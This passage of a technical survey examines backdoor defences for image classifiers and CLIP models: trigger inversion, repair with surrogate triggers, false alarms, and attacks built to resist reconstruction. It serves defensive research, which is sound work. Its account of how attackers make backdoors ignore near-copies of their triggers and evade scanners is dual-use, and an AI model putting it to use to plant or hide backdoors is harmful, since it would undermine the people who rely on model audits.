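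When inversion misses a faint trigger, it's often unclear which step failed. In DECREE's test on CTRL, the search may have missed a small solution, or there may have been none to find because CTRL didn't bring the triggered images close enough together to meet the 0.99 requirement. Researchers who know the trigger could check by starting the search from it. INACTIVE did pull its triggered images into a tight cluster, and DECREE still found only large masks, but INACTIVE's trigger differs for each image and may have no small universal substitute. A search can also miss a trigger with a small trigger effective radius, meaning one that stops working after a slight alteration.

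A defender can detect a backdoor by finding a perturbation that activates it, even if it differs from the attacker's trigger, but that perturbation may not be enough to repair the model. For Trojan Square, the recovered pattern had less than a tenth of the real trigger's mask size and was in a different place. Wang and colleagues used it to identify the neurons that the backdoor relied on, and disabled 30% of the neurons in one layer. The recovered pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, so a defender who tested the repair with that pattern would have thought the model was nearly safe, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

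Retraining worked much better. The team stamped the recovered pattern on some clean images, kept their correct labels and briefly trained the model on them, which cut the real trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 3.7%. Much of this drop came from the retraining itself, since retraining on clean images without the pattern cut the rate to 10.9%. On the four models with white-square triggers, however, retraining on clean images alone left the rate above 93%, while adding the recovered patterns brought it below 7%.

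Neural Cleanse can also flag a clean class, which leads the defender to suspect a backdoor that nobody planted. In the model with 1,283 faces, it flagged the real target and 23 clean classes. This isn't surprising, since about 29 classes would fall below the threshold by chance if mask sizes followed a normal distribution, although it flagged none in the clean version of the model. Wang and colleagues consider these false alarms harmless because inputs really are easier to push into the flagged classes, and repairing those classes reduced accuracy by less than 1%. False alarms may be acceptable to someone who wants a more robust model, but they are a problem for a customer deciding whether to accuse a supplier of sabotage.

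Better searches can make these alarms more likely, because clean models also have weaknesses that a search can find. In a clean ImageNet classifier, Tao and colleagues found a pattern of 822 pixels, under 2% of the image, that made it label 70% of new photographs of loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. The pattern only had to work on turtles, which is easier than working on every image. Jindal and colleagues warn that inversion can also converge on universal adversarial noise. In their comparison, Neural Cleanse flagged many clean classes and missed most of the real targets.

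Accuracy figures can hide this combination of errors. If researchers record only which models a method flags, Neural Cleanse's one hit on Poison-then-Hide counts as a correct detection, even though it identified the wrong class and the defender would then repair that class.

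## Can the trigger be read off an image that was caught?

If the trigger is a visible patch, one misclassified image from a customer is usually enough for the provider to find the patch and repair the encoder. When Liu, Reiter and Gong tried the same repair against a faint whole-image trigger in 2024, the attack remained mostly effective.

### Repairing an encoder from two images

Liu and colleagues' repair uses two images from the customer. For example, x_b might be a triggered photograph of a cat that the classifier labelled "truck", and x_r a photograph of another cat that it labelled correctly. The provider can't use the wrong label, but it can see that the two cats' feature vectors aren't similar, though they should be.

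Let h be the backdoored encoder and h′ the copy under repair. The repair minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- effectiveness: −s(h′(x_b), h′(x_r))
- locality: −s(h′(x), h(x)), averaged over a set of clean images and x_r
- generalizability: −s(h′(x ⊕ t), h′(x)), averaged over the same images

Here s is cosine similarity and x ⊕ t is the image x with the trigger t. The effectiveness loss corrects the encoder's vector for the reported image, and the locality loss keeps the vectors of clean images from changing. The provider needs only the customer's two images and some clean ones for both losses. The generalizability loss trains the encoder to ignore the trigger on any image, so the provider has to know the trigger.

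Liu and colleagues tested each loss on a backdoor planted with BadEncoder, whose trigger was a white square of 10×10 pixels. The full repair cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 2.4%. Without the generalizability loss, the rate was still 26.5%. Without the locality loss, clean accuracy fell from 77% to 49%. Without the effectiveness loss, the reported image stayed misclassified, although the attack succeeded on only 2.7% of other images.

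The customer can't do this well alone. When the researchers retrained only the downstream classifier, using the exact trigger, the attack success rate fell to 3.5%. But because the encoder was still distorting the triggered images' feature vectors, the classifier labeled only 59% of those images correctly, compared with 73% after the encoder repair.

### Finding a patch by covering it

To estimate the trigger, the provider measures how far apart the two cats are:

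d = 1 − s(h(x_b), h(x_r))

An attribution method then scores each pixel of x_b by its contribution to d. The default here is occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how much d changes.

Suppose d is 0.9. Covering a piece of background lowers it to 0.89, so that region scores 0.01. Covering the white square leaves an almost ordinary picture of a cat, so d falls to 0.3 and that region scores 0.6. A clustering algorithm then splits the pixels into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The provider takes the high-scoring pixels, with their positions and colours, as the trigger and pastes them onto clean images for the generalizability loss.

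Liu and colleagues compared occlusion with three other attribution methods on the white square:

| Method | Basis of the score | Attack success after repair | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | effect of covering a region | 2.4% | 73.4% |
| Grad-CAM | gradients at an inner layer, which pick out influential regions | 3.4% | 71.4% |
| Saliency map | gradient of d at each pixel | 11.9% | 61.7% |
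| Guided backpropagation | a filtered version of that gradient | 13.6% | 61.7% |

Occlusion and Grad-CAM recovered most of the square, while the two pixel-by-pixel methods recovered only part of it. Without a trigger estimate, 26.5% of the attack remained, and using even a partial square reduced that figure.

The method also worked on visible triggers that were harder to locate. For a trigger made of two squares in opposite corners, the repair left the attack's success rate at 3.8%. When the trigger was a square that appeared in a different place on each image, the rate stayed at 41% until the researchers also varied where they pasted the estimated trigger, which lowered it to 3.5%.

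### Covering part of a faint trigger

Suppose the attacker has instead added a fixed pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 0.01, and that removing all of it would lower d by the same 0.6. If the image is divided into 16 blocks and each block's share of the pattern contributes equally, covering one block lowers d by about 0.04. The drop could be even smaller, because an encoder may respond almost as strongly to fifteen sixteenths of the pattern as to all of it.

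Covering a block with grey can also change a pixel value by up to 0.5, fifty times as much as the trigger does. If the block contains the cat's face, hiding it may make the image less like the reference cat and raise d. The scores then depend more on what the photograph shows than on the trigger. The clustering algorithm still divides the pixels into two groups, so the provider gets an estimated trigger even if the scores contain no trace of the real one.

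A score map shows only where a trigger is, so a better map would not solve the problem. A patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so copying those pixels copies the trigger. A faint trigger δ is instead added to the whole image x, and the provider sees only the sum x + δ. A perfect map would mark every pixel, and the extracted "trigger" would be the entire caught photograph. Pasting it onto a clean image would just reproduce that photograph. The generalizability loss would then pull the feature vectors of all clean images towards the photograph's vector, which would not train the model to ignore δ.

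### The same repair with the exact trigger

Liu and colleagues made a whole-image perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and planted it with BadEncoder. They ran the repair once with the trigger they had estimated from the caught image and once with the exact trigger. The results for the white square are included for comparison.

| Trigger | Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy on triggered images |
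|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image | Before repair | 75.17% | 83.14% | 4.10% |
| | Repaired with estimated trigger | 75.40% | 59.82% | 18.43% |
| | Repaired with exact trigger | 76.25% | 7.35% | 71.71% |
| White square | Before repair | 76.46% | 99.82% | 0.10% |
| | Repaired with estimated trigger | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |

The last column matters because a triggered image can miss the attacker's target and still get a wrong label. After the repair with the estimated trigger, about 60% of triggered images went to the target class and 18% to the correct one, which leaves 22% in other wrong classes.

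Both repairs corrected the image the customer had reported, and neither reduced clean accuracy, but the backdoor still worked on most images. A provider who checked only the reported image and clean accuracy would have missed this.

The run with the exact trigger shows that the repair procedure can remove most of a faint whole-image backdoor. Both runs used the same encoder and losses, so the 52-point difference in attack success comes from the trigger estimate. Attack success with the exact trigger was still 7.35%, whereas a classifier with 76% accuracy that spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes would put about 2.6% of images in the target class.

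The control doesn't show which part of the estimated trigger was wrong. The exact trigger had the right pixels and values and was presumably applied the right way (added, not pasted), and the estimate may have been wrong in all three. The control also doesn't prove that a repair needs the exact trigger, since nobody tried versions between the estimate and the exact trigger.

It's also unclear whether the estimate helped. The first repair lowered the attack success rate by 23 points, but the effectiveness loss alone might have done that. For the white-square trigger, the effectiveness and locality losses together lowered it by 73 points without any trigger estimate. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat that test on the faint trigger.

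The experiment is a single comparison at one perturbation size. Occlusion was the study's default attribution method, and the paper reports no whole-image results for the other three. The trigger was fixed, so the result is weak evidence about triggers that change with each image. The attack also did not use latent matching. Adding it would probably not make the trigger any easier to recover with occlusion, but it could change how well the repair works even with the exact trigger.

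The provider could also aim a trigger search at the caught image's feature vector. That vector lies close to the attacker's target, so the search wouldn't need a list of classes. The experiment didn't include such a search.

### What would more caught images add?

A defender who had the original of a caught photograph could easily recover the trigger. Subtracting the original x from the caught image x + δ gives δ, apart from rounding and any pixels that were already black or white. If the trigger is universal, one such pair would be enough. The defender rarely has the original, though, because the attacker usually took or chose the photograph. Even if it came from a public website, the defender would need a copy with the same size and compression.

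If the trigger is universal, the defender can also try averaging. The average of many caught images is the average of their clean originals plus δ, and the defender can estimate the clean average from other images of the same kind. But photographs differ from one another far more than a faint trigger changes them. If a pixel's value typically varies by 0.25 between photographs, the average of n of them has an error of about 0.25/√n. With ten images the error is about 0.08, eight times a trigger of 0.01. Reducing the error to the size of the trigger takes 625 images, and reducing it to half that size takes 2,500. If the trigger differs from image to image, averaging mostly blurs it away.

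A defender can also try to reconstruct the original from the caught image. Researchers have studied this problem with adversarial examples, whose perturbations are just as faint. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) estimated a perturbation by reconstructing the image with standard compression and restoration methods and subtracting the result from the attacked version. Any real detail that the reconstruction loses then ends up in the estimated perturbation. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) found that plain denoising can closely reproduce the original and still give an estimated perturbation that doesn't affect the classifier as the real one did. They therefore added a classification requirement to the denoising.

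### BEAGLE separates the image from the trigger

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao et al., 2023) applied both ideas to backdoors. The defender has a backdoored classifier, about ten caught images and 100 unrelated clean images, and knows the true and target classes. The defender also has a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images of the relevant kind.

BEAGLE begins with a rough guess at the trigger and removes it from a caught image. The GAN turns the noisy result into a realistic picture, and comparing that picture with the caught image gives a better estimate of the trigger. Repeating these steps improves both, under several conditions:

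- the classifier gives the reconstructed image its true label
- adding the estimated trigger to the reconstructed image, or to any of the 100 clean ones, produces the target label
- the reconstructed image and the estimated trigger together reproduce the caught image

BEAGLE can describe a trigger in two ways. The first uses a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse. The second, suited to changes across the whole image, calculates each new pixel value as a weighted sum of the old values of that pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. A fixed additive trigger fits this form exactly, with a weight of 1 for the pixel itself, 0 for its neighbours, and δ as the constant. Shifting weight to a neighbour imitates a slight bend, as in WaNet. BEAGLE tests both descriptions and keeps the one whose trigger works more often.

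Cheng and colleagues compared BEAGLE with Februus, a 2020 defence that locates a trigger with Grad-CAM, cuts out the region and fills the hole with a GAN. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10. It expresses trigger sizes and errors as the uniform pixel change that would give the reported PSNR.

| Attack | Size of real trigger | Error in BEAGLE's version | Success of Februus's trigger | Success of BEAGLE's trigger |
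|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 19/255 | 9/255 | 100% | 100% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 30/255 | 10/255 | 44% | 94% |
| Blend (fixed noise) | 19/255 | 13/255 | 21% | 100% |
| WaNet (bending) | 8/255 | 11/255 | 12% | 90% |
| Invisible (computed by a network) | 7/255 | 11/255 | 10% | 92% |

Februus fails on the whole-image triggers much as occlusion did in the encoder, which suggests that the problem is looking for a region, not the particular attribution method. BEAGLE's triggers work on at least 90% of images in every row.

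However, the triggers BEAGLE recovers are inaccurate copies. The error is between 9/255 and 13/255 whatever the attack, and for the two faintest triggers, WaNet and Invisible, it is larger than the trigger itself. For those two, the clean image was closer in pixel values to the truly triggered version than the same image with BEAGLE's trigger was. Their recovered triggers are therefore better understood as surrogates, although the paper describes its recovered triggers as closely resembling the originals. Liu and colleagues' perturbation was only about 2.6/255, so an error of this size would be about four times as large as the trigger.

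The result for LIRA is similar. The recovered trigger activated the backdoor on 91% of images, with an error equivalent to 17/255. LIRA's original bound was only about 1.3/255, so unless Cheng and colleagues used a much stronger version, most of what BEAGLE recovered was not LIRA's trigger. Even so, when Cheng and colleagues retrained models on images with surrogate triggers for WaNet and Invisible, the real triggers' success rates fell below 3%.

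### How much do the caught images contribute?

The number of caught images made little difference. For WaNet, the trigger that Cheng and colleagues recovered from two caught images worked 94% of the time, compared with 91% from five and 90% from ten. The number of clean images mattered much more. With ten caught images, cutting the clean ones from 100 to 50 lowered the success rate to 78%, and cutting them to ten lowered it to 28%. A trigger that has to work on 100 clean images can't depend much on the details of any one of them.

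Having some caught images probably helps. ABS, a trigger search that uses none, found triggers that worked on 21% of images for WaNet and 41% for Invisible, compared with 90% and 92% for BEAGLE. But ABS also used a simpler description of how a trigger changes an image, so the gap can't all be credited to the caught images.

More reports helped only slightly with the encoder repair. When Liu and colleagues repaired the white-square backdoor three times, with a new report each time, the attack success rate fell from 3.4% after the first repair to 2.3% and then 2.0%, while clean accuracy dropped from 76.5% to 74.9%. But a backdoor with several triggers needs at least one report for each. In a test with a red and a blue square, the attack succeeded 38% of the time after the first repair and 2% after the second.

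A defender also can't be sure that every reported image contains a trigger, because all classifiers make ordinary mistakes. Given five triggered images and five ordinary mistakes, BEAGLE still produced triggers that worked about 90% of the time. The result was more worrying when BEAGLE was given a clean model and ten adversarial examples, all misclassified as the same class. It produced a "trigger" that worked on 70% of clean images, although the model had no backdoor. A scanner that Cheng and colleagues built from this result still correctly cleared all ten clean models they tried it on.

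Caught images from one model can also help find backdoors in others. BEAGLE summarises the triggers it recovers from several models and uses the summary to guide a search in new ones. For LIRA, caught images from three models were enough to raise ABS's accuracy from 60% to 98% on 40 other models. The approach depends on having seen the same kind of attack. A scanner built from patch triggers, for example, identified none of 20 models with WaNet.

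All of these tests used classifiers. BEAGLE's conditions refer to true and target labels, so an encoder's provider would have to restate them in terms of feature vectors before using BEAGLE.

### Later work on caught images

Looking for the trigger in one region of the image remains popular. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which divides a caught image into segments, repaints them one at a time and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. TRIM needs no access to the model's weights, and it cut the success rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 3%. It skips any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image, since repainting the main object would change the prediction anyway, so it cannot isolate a trigger that covers the whole image. The tests included no faint universal trigger. TRIM did worst against a trigger that varies with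 the image, where 16% of attacks still succeeded.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gave a theoretical answer to how many caught inputs a defender needs. If the trigger influenced training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the attacker's training procedure learned to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with the same number of representative examples, each correctly marked as triggered or not, can therefore run the same procedure and recognise the trigger equally well.

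Kaneko tested this on language models, using a secret rule about number sequences as the trigger. With ten triggered examples, neither the attackers' models nor the defenders' did better than chance. With 10,000, the attackers' models recognised the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85% to 93%.

The proof doesn't cover attacks like LIRA, which optimise the trigger and the model together. For simpler attacks, it guarantees success only to a defender who has caught as many triggered inputs as the attacker trained on. Attackers who retrain an encoder typically use thousands of images, while the provider in Liu and colleagues' experiment had one. Even a defender who succeeds gets only a test for whether the trigger is present. To use that test in the generalizability loss, the provider would still have to work out a perturbation to add to clean images.

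## When is an inexact copy of the trigger good enough?

A defender may want to detect a backdoor, remove it, or learn the exact pattern the attacker uses. For detection, a rough copy of the trigger is often enough, as long as it works much better than anything a similar search finds for the other classes. Removal is more demanding, because a model that resists the recovered pattern may still respond to the attacker's trigger, as the Trojan Square model did. Learning the exact pattern requires a copy that closely matches the trigger's pixels, and the searches that do well at detection and removal don't provide one.

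### How CLIP-Inspector searches

Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector for prompt-tuned CLIP classifiers. For each candidate class c, it looks for one perturbation δ that makes the classifier choose c whatever the image shows. It minimises, averaged over the defender's images x,

(highest score of any other class for x + δ) − (score of c for x + δ)

while keeping every value in δ within 4/255. This objective is a margin loss, and it is negative when c beats its strongest rival. Suppose an image scores 0.30 for "cat", 0.28 for "truck" and 0.10 for "ship", and the candidate is "truck". The loss is 0.02, and the search has to close that gap. The score for "ship" doesn't matter.

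In a test on four datasets, triggers found with the margin loss worked on 91% of images. Triggers found with the usual classification penalty worked on 81%, and those found by simply raising the candidate's score worked on 78%.

The search can change every pixel. It uses 1,000 unlabelled photographs from a public collection, none of which show the candidate classes. These photographs work because the attacker's trigger also works on unrelated images. Photographs from the customer's own task would have raised the average success of the reconstructed BadCLIP triggers only from 95% to 99%. With only 100 unrelated photographs, the average fell to 60%, and success on a dataset of human actions fell from 84% to 1%.

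After the search, CLIP-Inspector records how often each class's trigger works on new images and how low the loss was on average. The target of a backdoor should have a high success rate and a low loss, so the class's anomaly score is

S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the class exceeds the average for all classes in the same model. The method standardises these scores once more and flags the model if any class reaches 2.

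### Results on 50 models

For each of ten datasets, Jindal and colleagues trained one clean model and four backdoored ones. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. Its AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.973. Pixel Backdoor's AUROC was 0.687, and Neural Cleanse's was 0.495, about the same as guessing.

The table shows how many of the ten targets each method found for each attack, with the number of clean classes it wrongly flagged in brackets.

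| Attack | Trigger | CLIP-Inspector | Pixel Backdoor | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | faint, whole image | 9 (0) | 6 (11) | 1 (30) |
| WaNet | faint, bends whole image | 8 (1) | 2 (11) | 1 (35) |
| SIBA | faint, about 3% of pixels | 10 (0) | 6 (15) | 0 (32) |
| Blended | visible, whole image | 10 (1) | 10 (8) | 2 (24) |

Only BadCLIP and WaNet have triggers that are both faint and spread over the whole image, and CLIP-Inspector found 17 of their 20 targets. CLIP-Inspector could not have reproduced the Blended trigger, which changes some pixel values by 40/255 or more, ten times the search's bound. It instead found a much fainter surrogate that worked on 99% of images in one dataset.

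The three errors were a false alarm on a clean model for aircraft types, a missed WaNet backdoor in a model for textures, and a missed BadCLIP backdoor in a model for satellite images. Jindal and colleagues attribute these errors to classes that are hard to tell apart. Even the clean models for these tasks labelled at most about half of the images correctly when tested on classes they weren't trained on.

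The published counts also imply that CLIP-Inspector flagged the wrong class in the satellite model with WaNet. The figure of 47 includes this case as a correct verdict on the model, but a customer who acted on it would repair the wrong class.

There is little evidence on false alarms, because only ten of the 50 models were clean. The detector wrongly flagged one of them. A detector that flagged every model would have been 80% accurate, since the other 40 had a backdoor.

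CLIP-Inspector also needs a list of classes that includes the target. The experiments always included the true target among at most 50 candidates. In practice, a CLIP classifier can accept any phrase as a class, so the auditor has to know which phrases the customer will use. A scan of 50 classes takes under an hour on one data-centre processor, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for Pixel Backdoor, so scanning a longer list is practical.

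The method doesn't depend on prompt tuning. It identified the target in three models whose image encoders had learned to respond to blended-in noise, a triangle or text. Jin and colleagues used an adapted version to flag their Poison-then-Hide models.

### Clean models also respond to faint patterns

A search that accepts any working perturbation may find one even in a model that nobody has tampered with. Huang and colleagues describe a targeted version of their universal attack that pushes any image's vector towards the vector of a text the attacker chooses. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports targeted universal perturbations that succeeded up to 99.4% of the time on normally trained classifiers.

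Such patterns may work by imitating a class's own features. In *Universal Soldier* (2023), a search on a small digit classifier tended to find the digit's distinctive features for clean classes and the trigger's features for the backdoored class. The trigger was stronger, but according to the paper, some class features in larger datasets, such as traffic signs, may be strong enough to give perturbations as small as a real trigger.

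CLIP-Inspector relies on a planted backdoor being much easier to activate than these natural weaknesses. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, the most susceptible class in the clean model reached 34%. In the BadCLIP model, the target class reached 95% and the next class 28%. The gap was smaller with WaNet, where the target class reached 73% and the next class 23%.

Comparing classes is not enough by itself, because a standardised score ignores the absolute size of a gap. If one of 50 classes has a trigger that works on 95% of images and the other 49 have triggers that each work on 5%, the standard deviation is 12.6 points and the top trigger is 88.2 points above the average, so its z-score is 7. If the top trigger works on only 34% of images, both numbers shrink in proportion and the z-score is still 7. A clean model with one slightly weak class could therefore look as suspicious as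 a backdoored one.

Jindal and colleagues seem to have a safeguard against this. In the supplement, they treat one anomaly score as invalid because the reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half of the images. If they applied this rule to every model, it would clear the Caltech101 model, whose best trigger worked on only 34% of images. But they don't list the rule in the main procedure, so it isn't clear how many of the ten clean models' results depended on it.

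The perturbation bound matters for the same reason. CLIP-Inspector uses a bound of 4/255, the same as the BadCLIP attacker, and reports no results for any other. A higher bound would let the search reproduce stronger triggers, but it would also strengthen the patterns it finds for clean classes. The Blended result suggests that a low bound is often safer, since a weak surrogate can substitute for a strong trigger.

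The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes trigger inversion as quite effective in settings that cover more than half of the programme's datasets, but says it can work poorly when a trigger is designed to look like an ordinary pattern in the data.

### Repair with a surrogate trigger

To remove the backdoor, Jindal and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to clean images, kept their correct labels and fine-tuned the prompt on them. Unlike detection, this requires labelled images from the customer's task. Across five attacks and ten datasets, the average success rate of the attackers' real triggers fell from 84.37% to 6.10%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 81%.

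Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor whatever images the defender uses, so the researchers repeated the repair with other inputs. These are the attack success rates:

| Images used for fine-tuning | BadCLIP | WaNet | Average, five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 99.0% | 92.7% | 84.4% |
| Clean images | 85.2% | 82.6% | 64.6% |
| Random noise added | 73.3% | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Surrogate for a wrong class added | 60.3% | 70.0% | 47.0% |
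| Surrogate for the target added | 7.6% | 5.3% | 6.1% |

The averages understate how much the right surrogate matters for faint whole-image triggers because they include SIBA, whose success rate fell from 66% to 8% when the repair used clean images alone. For BadCLIP and WaNet, only the surrogate for the target class came close to removing the backdoor. If a defender flags the wrong class, as happened with the satellite model, the repair is therefore likely to fail.

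Repairing Liu, Reiter and Gong's encoder with the exact trigger cut attack success to 7%, while repairing it with an estimate from one caught image left it at 60%. CLIP-Inspector's surrogates did about as well as that exact trigger. The models and repair methods differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a defender evidently doesn't always need the exact trigger. CLIP-Inspector's surrogate had to change the classifier's answer on many photographs, which makes it much more likely to activate the backdoor than an estimate from one image.

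### An attacker who expects a surrogate

An attacker who knows about CLIP-Inspector might try to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. Jindal and colleagues simulated this by planting BadCLIP, freezing the trigger and training the model further. They trained it to keep classifying images with the exact trigger as the target class, but to give images with a noisy copy of the trigger their correct label.

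This hurt the attacker more than the defender. The real trigger's success rate fell from 99% to 64% on the classes used in training and from 97% to 48% on new classes. The defender's reconstructed triggers fell from an average success rate of 95% to 70%, and fine-tuning on them cut the attack's success rate to 4%.

The researchers still counted eight of the ten backdoors as detected by CLIP-Inspector. It missed the satellite model because the anomaly score was too low, and they excluded the human-action model because its reconstructed trigger worked on only 31% of images. The texture model's reconstructed trigger worked on only 32%, so the same rule would exclude that model too, leaving seven detections.

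On some datasets, the surrogate did better than the attacker's own trigger. For a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, the surrogate worked on 97% of images and the real trigger on 68%, although the two figures come from different sets of images. The extra training taught the model to reject random variations on the trigger, but a search that follows the gradient to the most effective pattern may find one that random noise would hardly ever produce.

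Jindal and colleagues conclude that any adaptation that makes detection harder would also harm the attack. They tested only one such adaptation, which is not enough to support such a general claim.

### UNICORN changes how the image is described

CLIP-Inspector adds the same pattern to every image, so it can only approximate a trigger such as WaNet's, which warps the image. Earlier, in 2023, Wang and colleagues tried to search for a wider range of triggers with UNICORN.

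A change to every pixel can be a small change if the image is described in another way. A faint wave across a picture alters thousands of pixel values, for example, but only a few numbers in a description of the picture as a sum of waves. UNICORN learns a suitable description during the search, using two neural networks, φ and ψ:

x′ = ψ[(1 − m)φ(x) + mp]

The first network, φ, converts the image x into the new description. The mask m and pattern p then change part of that description, as in Neural Cleanse, and ψ converts the result back into an image. If φ and ψ returned their inputs unchanged, this would be Neural Cleanse's formula.

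Networks this flexible could turn any photograph into a picture of the target class, so the search has three constraints. Converting an image to the new description and back without adding a trigger must leave it nearly unchanged. The mask may cover only about a tenth of the new description, and the triggered image must look like the original, with an SSIM above 0.85.

UNICORN's last constraint is that the classifier must still return the target when about a tenth of its inner activations come from a triggered image and the rest from an unrelated clean one. The idea is that a planted trigger overrides the content of the picture, while the classifier usually weighs a natural feature of a class against that content. Without this constraint, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65% on one type of network.

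Wang and colleagues tested eight triggers, but only two, WaNet and BppAttack, were both faint and spread over the whole image. BppAttack reduces each colour to 32 shades, so rounding changes a value by at most about 4/255. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, UNICORN's triggers worked on 99.9% of images for WaNet and 99.3% for BppAttack, far more than Neural Cleanse's did.

The other six triggers were a small patch, a blended picture, a fairly strong wave and three photo filters. None was like BadCLIP's trigger, a faint pattern added identically to every image, so UNICORN's results don't show how well it would work on that kind.

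The detection test covered only one faint trigger, WaNet. UNICORN flagged 18 of 20 backdoored models and one of 20 clean ones, for an accuracy of 92.5%, while Neural Cleanse reached 67.5%. UNICORN flags a class if the trigger recovered for it works on more than 90% of images. It doesn't compare classes with each other, so its protection against false alarms comes from the constraints on the trigger search.

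*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) credits two later methods, BTI-DBF and BAN, with making feature-space searches more efficient and more sensitive. But Jindal and colleagues argue that UNICORN and similar methods don't suit prompt-tuned CLIP, because they look for abnormal image features and the backdoor hardly changes the image features in that model.

### InverTune uses an adversarial perturbation as a clue

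Universal adversarial perturbations can help find a backdoor as well as cause false alarms. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find the attacker's target class in CLIP models with backdoored image encoders. It computes one universal perturbation meant to cause errors of any kind, then identifies the most common wrong class. This works because the attacker's class is often the easiest wrong answer to induce in a backdoored model. It also avoids a separate search for each class, which would be slow with the 1,000 labels used in the paper.

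The target in most of the experiments was "mushroom". With the patch-based attack also called BadCLIP, the share of images classified as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. With WaNet, it rose by only 26.4 points, barely more than the 26.0-point rise for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

InverTune then reconstructs a trigger for that class by stamping a pattern through a mask. The objective rewards similarity to the target's text vector and penalises visible changes, large changes to the image's vector and, lightly, the size of the mask. Making the mask-size penalty ten times as strong reduced the share of images on which the reconstructed trigger worked from 91% to 20% for WaNet, a whole-image trigger, and from 84% to 43% for a small patch.

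To repair the model, InverTune finds the neurons that react most to the reconstructed trigger and retrains only those, so that they behave the same with and without it. Against WaNet, this cut attack success from 96.2% to 0.09%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.6% to 54.8%. Of the six attacks, only WaNet used a trigger that was both faint and spread over the whole image. The other five triggers were three patches, a visible layer of noise and a wave of up to 60/255.

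Sun and colleagues also tried skipping the reconstruction and repairing the model with the universal perturbation itself. Attack success after each kind of repair was:

| Attack | Universal perturbation | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 25.7% | 0.09% |
| BadCLIP (patch-based) | 54.3% | 0.49% |
| Average of six attacks | 53.2% | 0.13% |

A perturbation can therefore be good enough to reveal the target but not to repair the model. The paper includes a theorem that the universal perturbation is "functionally equivalent" to the trigger, but the theorem assumes that the search follows the direction the backdoor created. The repair results contradict this equivalence, and so do the paper's measurements of the feature vectors, in which images with the perturbation and images with the trigger formed separate clusters. Both clusters were near the target's text vector, but the encoder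 apparently processed the two kinds of image differently.

The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to work every time for the repair to succeed. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew every detail of InverTune and trained a backdoor to resist reconstruction. The reconstructed trigger then worked on only 64% of images, yet the repair cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0.01%. This test used a patch as the trigger, so a faint trigger might behave differently.

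Choosing the right class mattered more. When the researchers gave InverTune "agaric" as the target, repairing the patch-based backdoor still left attack success at only 1%, but with "bee", a class chosen at random, attack success after the repair was 79%.

On a clean CLIP model, the favoured class changed between runs, and the triggers reconstructed for two such classes worked on less than 0.2% of images. Repairing the model anyway lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Sun and colleagues suggest that this contrast with backdoored models could help detect backdoors, but they haven't tested it as a detector, and one clean model isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

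### How close are the copies to the attacker's pattern?

A reconstructed trigger can have the same effect as the real one without looking like it. Jindal and colleagues compare triggered images with their clean originals and report an average SSIM of 0.96 for the real BadCLIP trigger and about 0.94 for the reconstructed one. These scores show that both triggers are faint, but not whether they resemble each other. CLIP-Inspector's reconstructed triggers score 0.93 to 0.94 whatever the attack, even for Blended, where the real trigger scores 0.51.

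Wang and colleagues compared real and recovered triggers more directly, by measuring the cosine similarity between the inner features they produced in one type of network. It was 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for WaNet and 0.69 for BppAttack. The recovered triggers worked on 86% of images for WaNet and 96% for BppAttack, so the copy that worked more often was the less faithful one. A high success rate therefore does not show that a defender has found the attacker's pattern. Someone who wanted to search stored uploads for the attacker's images, or to show that two models came from the same attacker, would need a closer match.

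## Can a backdoor be made to ignore near-copies of its trigger?

An attacker can train a model to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered versions of it. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues showed that this makes several trigger-search methods much less reliable, especially when the trigger is a visible patch. The training seems to help less in hiding faint whole-image triggers, and if it makes the backdoor too sensitive to small changes, the backdoor may stop working when someone compresses or resizes the image.

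### How much error does a trigger tolerate?

Zhu and colleagues measure this tolerance with the trigger effective radius. For one triggered image, this radius is the size of the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that changes the model's prediction. A backdoor's radius is the average over many images. The definition doesn't specify a norm, but the paper's theory uses ℓ2, as does the example below.

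However the attacker trains the model, a trigger's radius can't exceed the trigger's own size, because removing the trigger completely is a change of that size and stops it working. On a 32×32 image, the limit is 17.3 for a white 10×10-pixel patch on black, but only 0.55 for a pattern that changes all 3,072 values by 0.01.

Suppose every value of the faint pattern is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a defender's copy has the right sign on 90% of them. The other 307 values are each off by 0.02, so the copy's ℓ2 error is

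0.02 × √307 = 0.35

The copy is sure to work only if the radius exceeds 0.35. Otherwise it may fail. Other copies compare as follows:

| Correct signs | Wrong values | ℓ2 error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 31 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 307 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 768 | 0.55 |
| 50% (guessing) | 1,536 | 0.78 |

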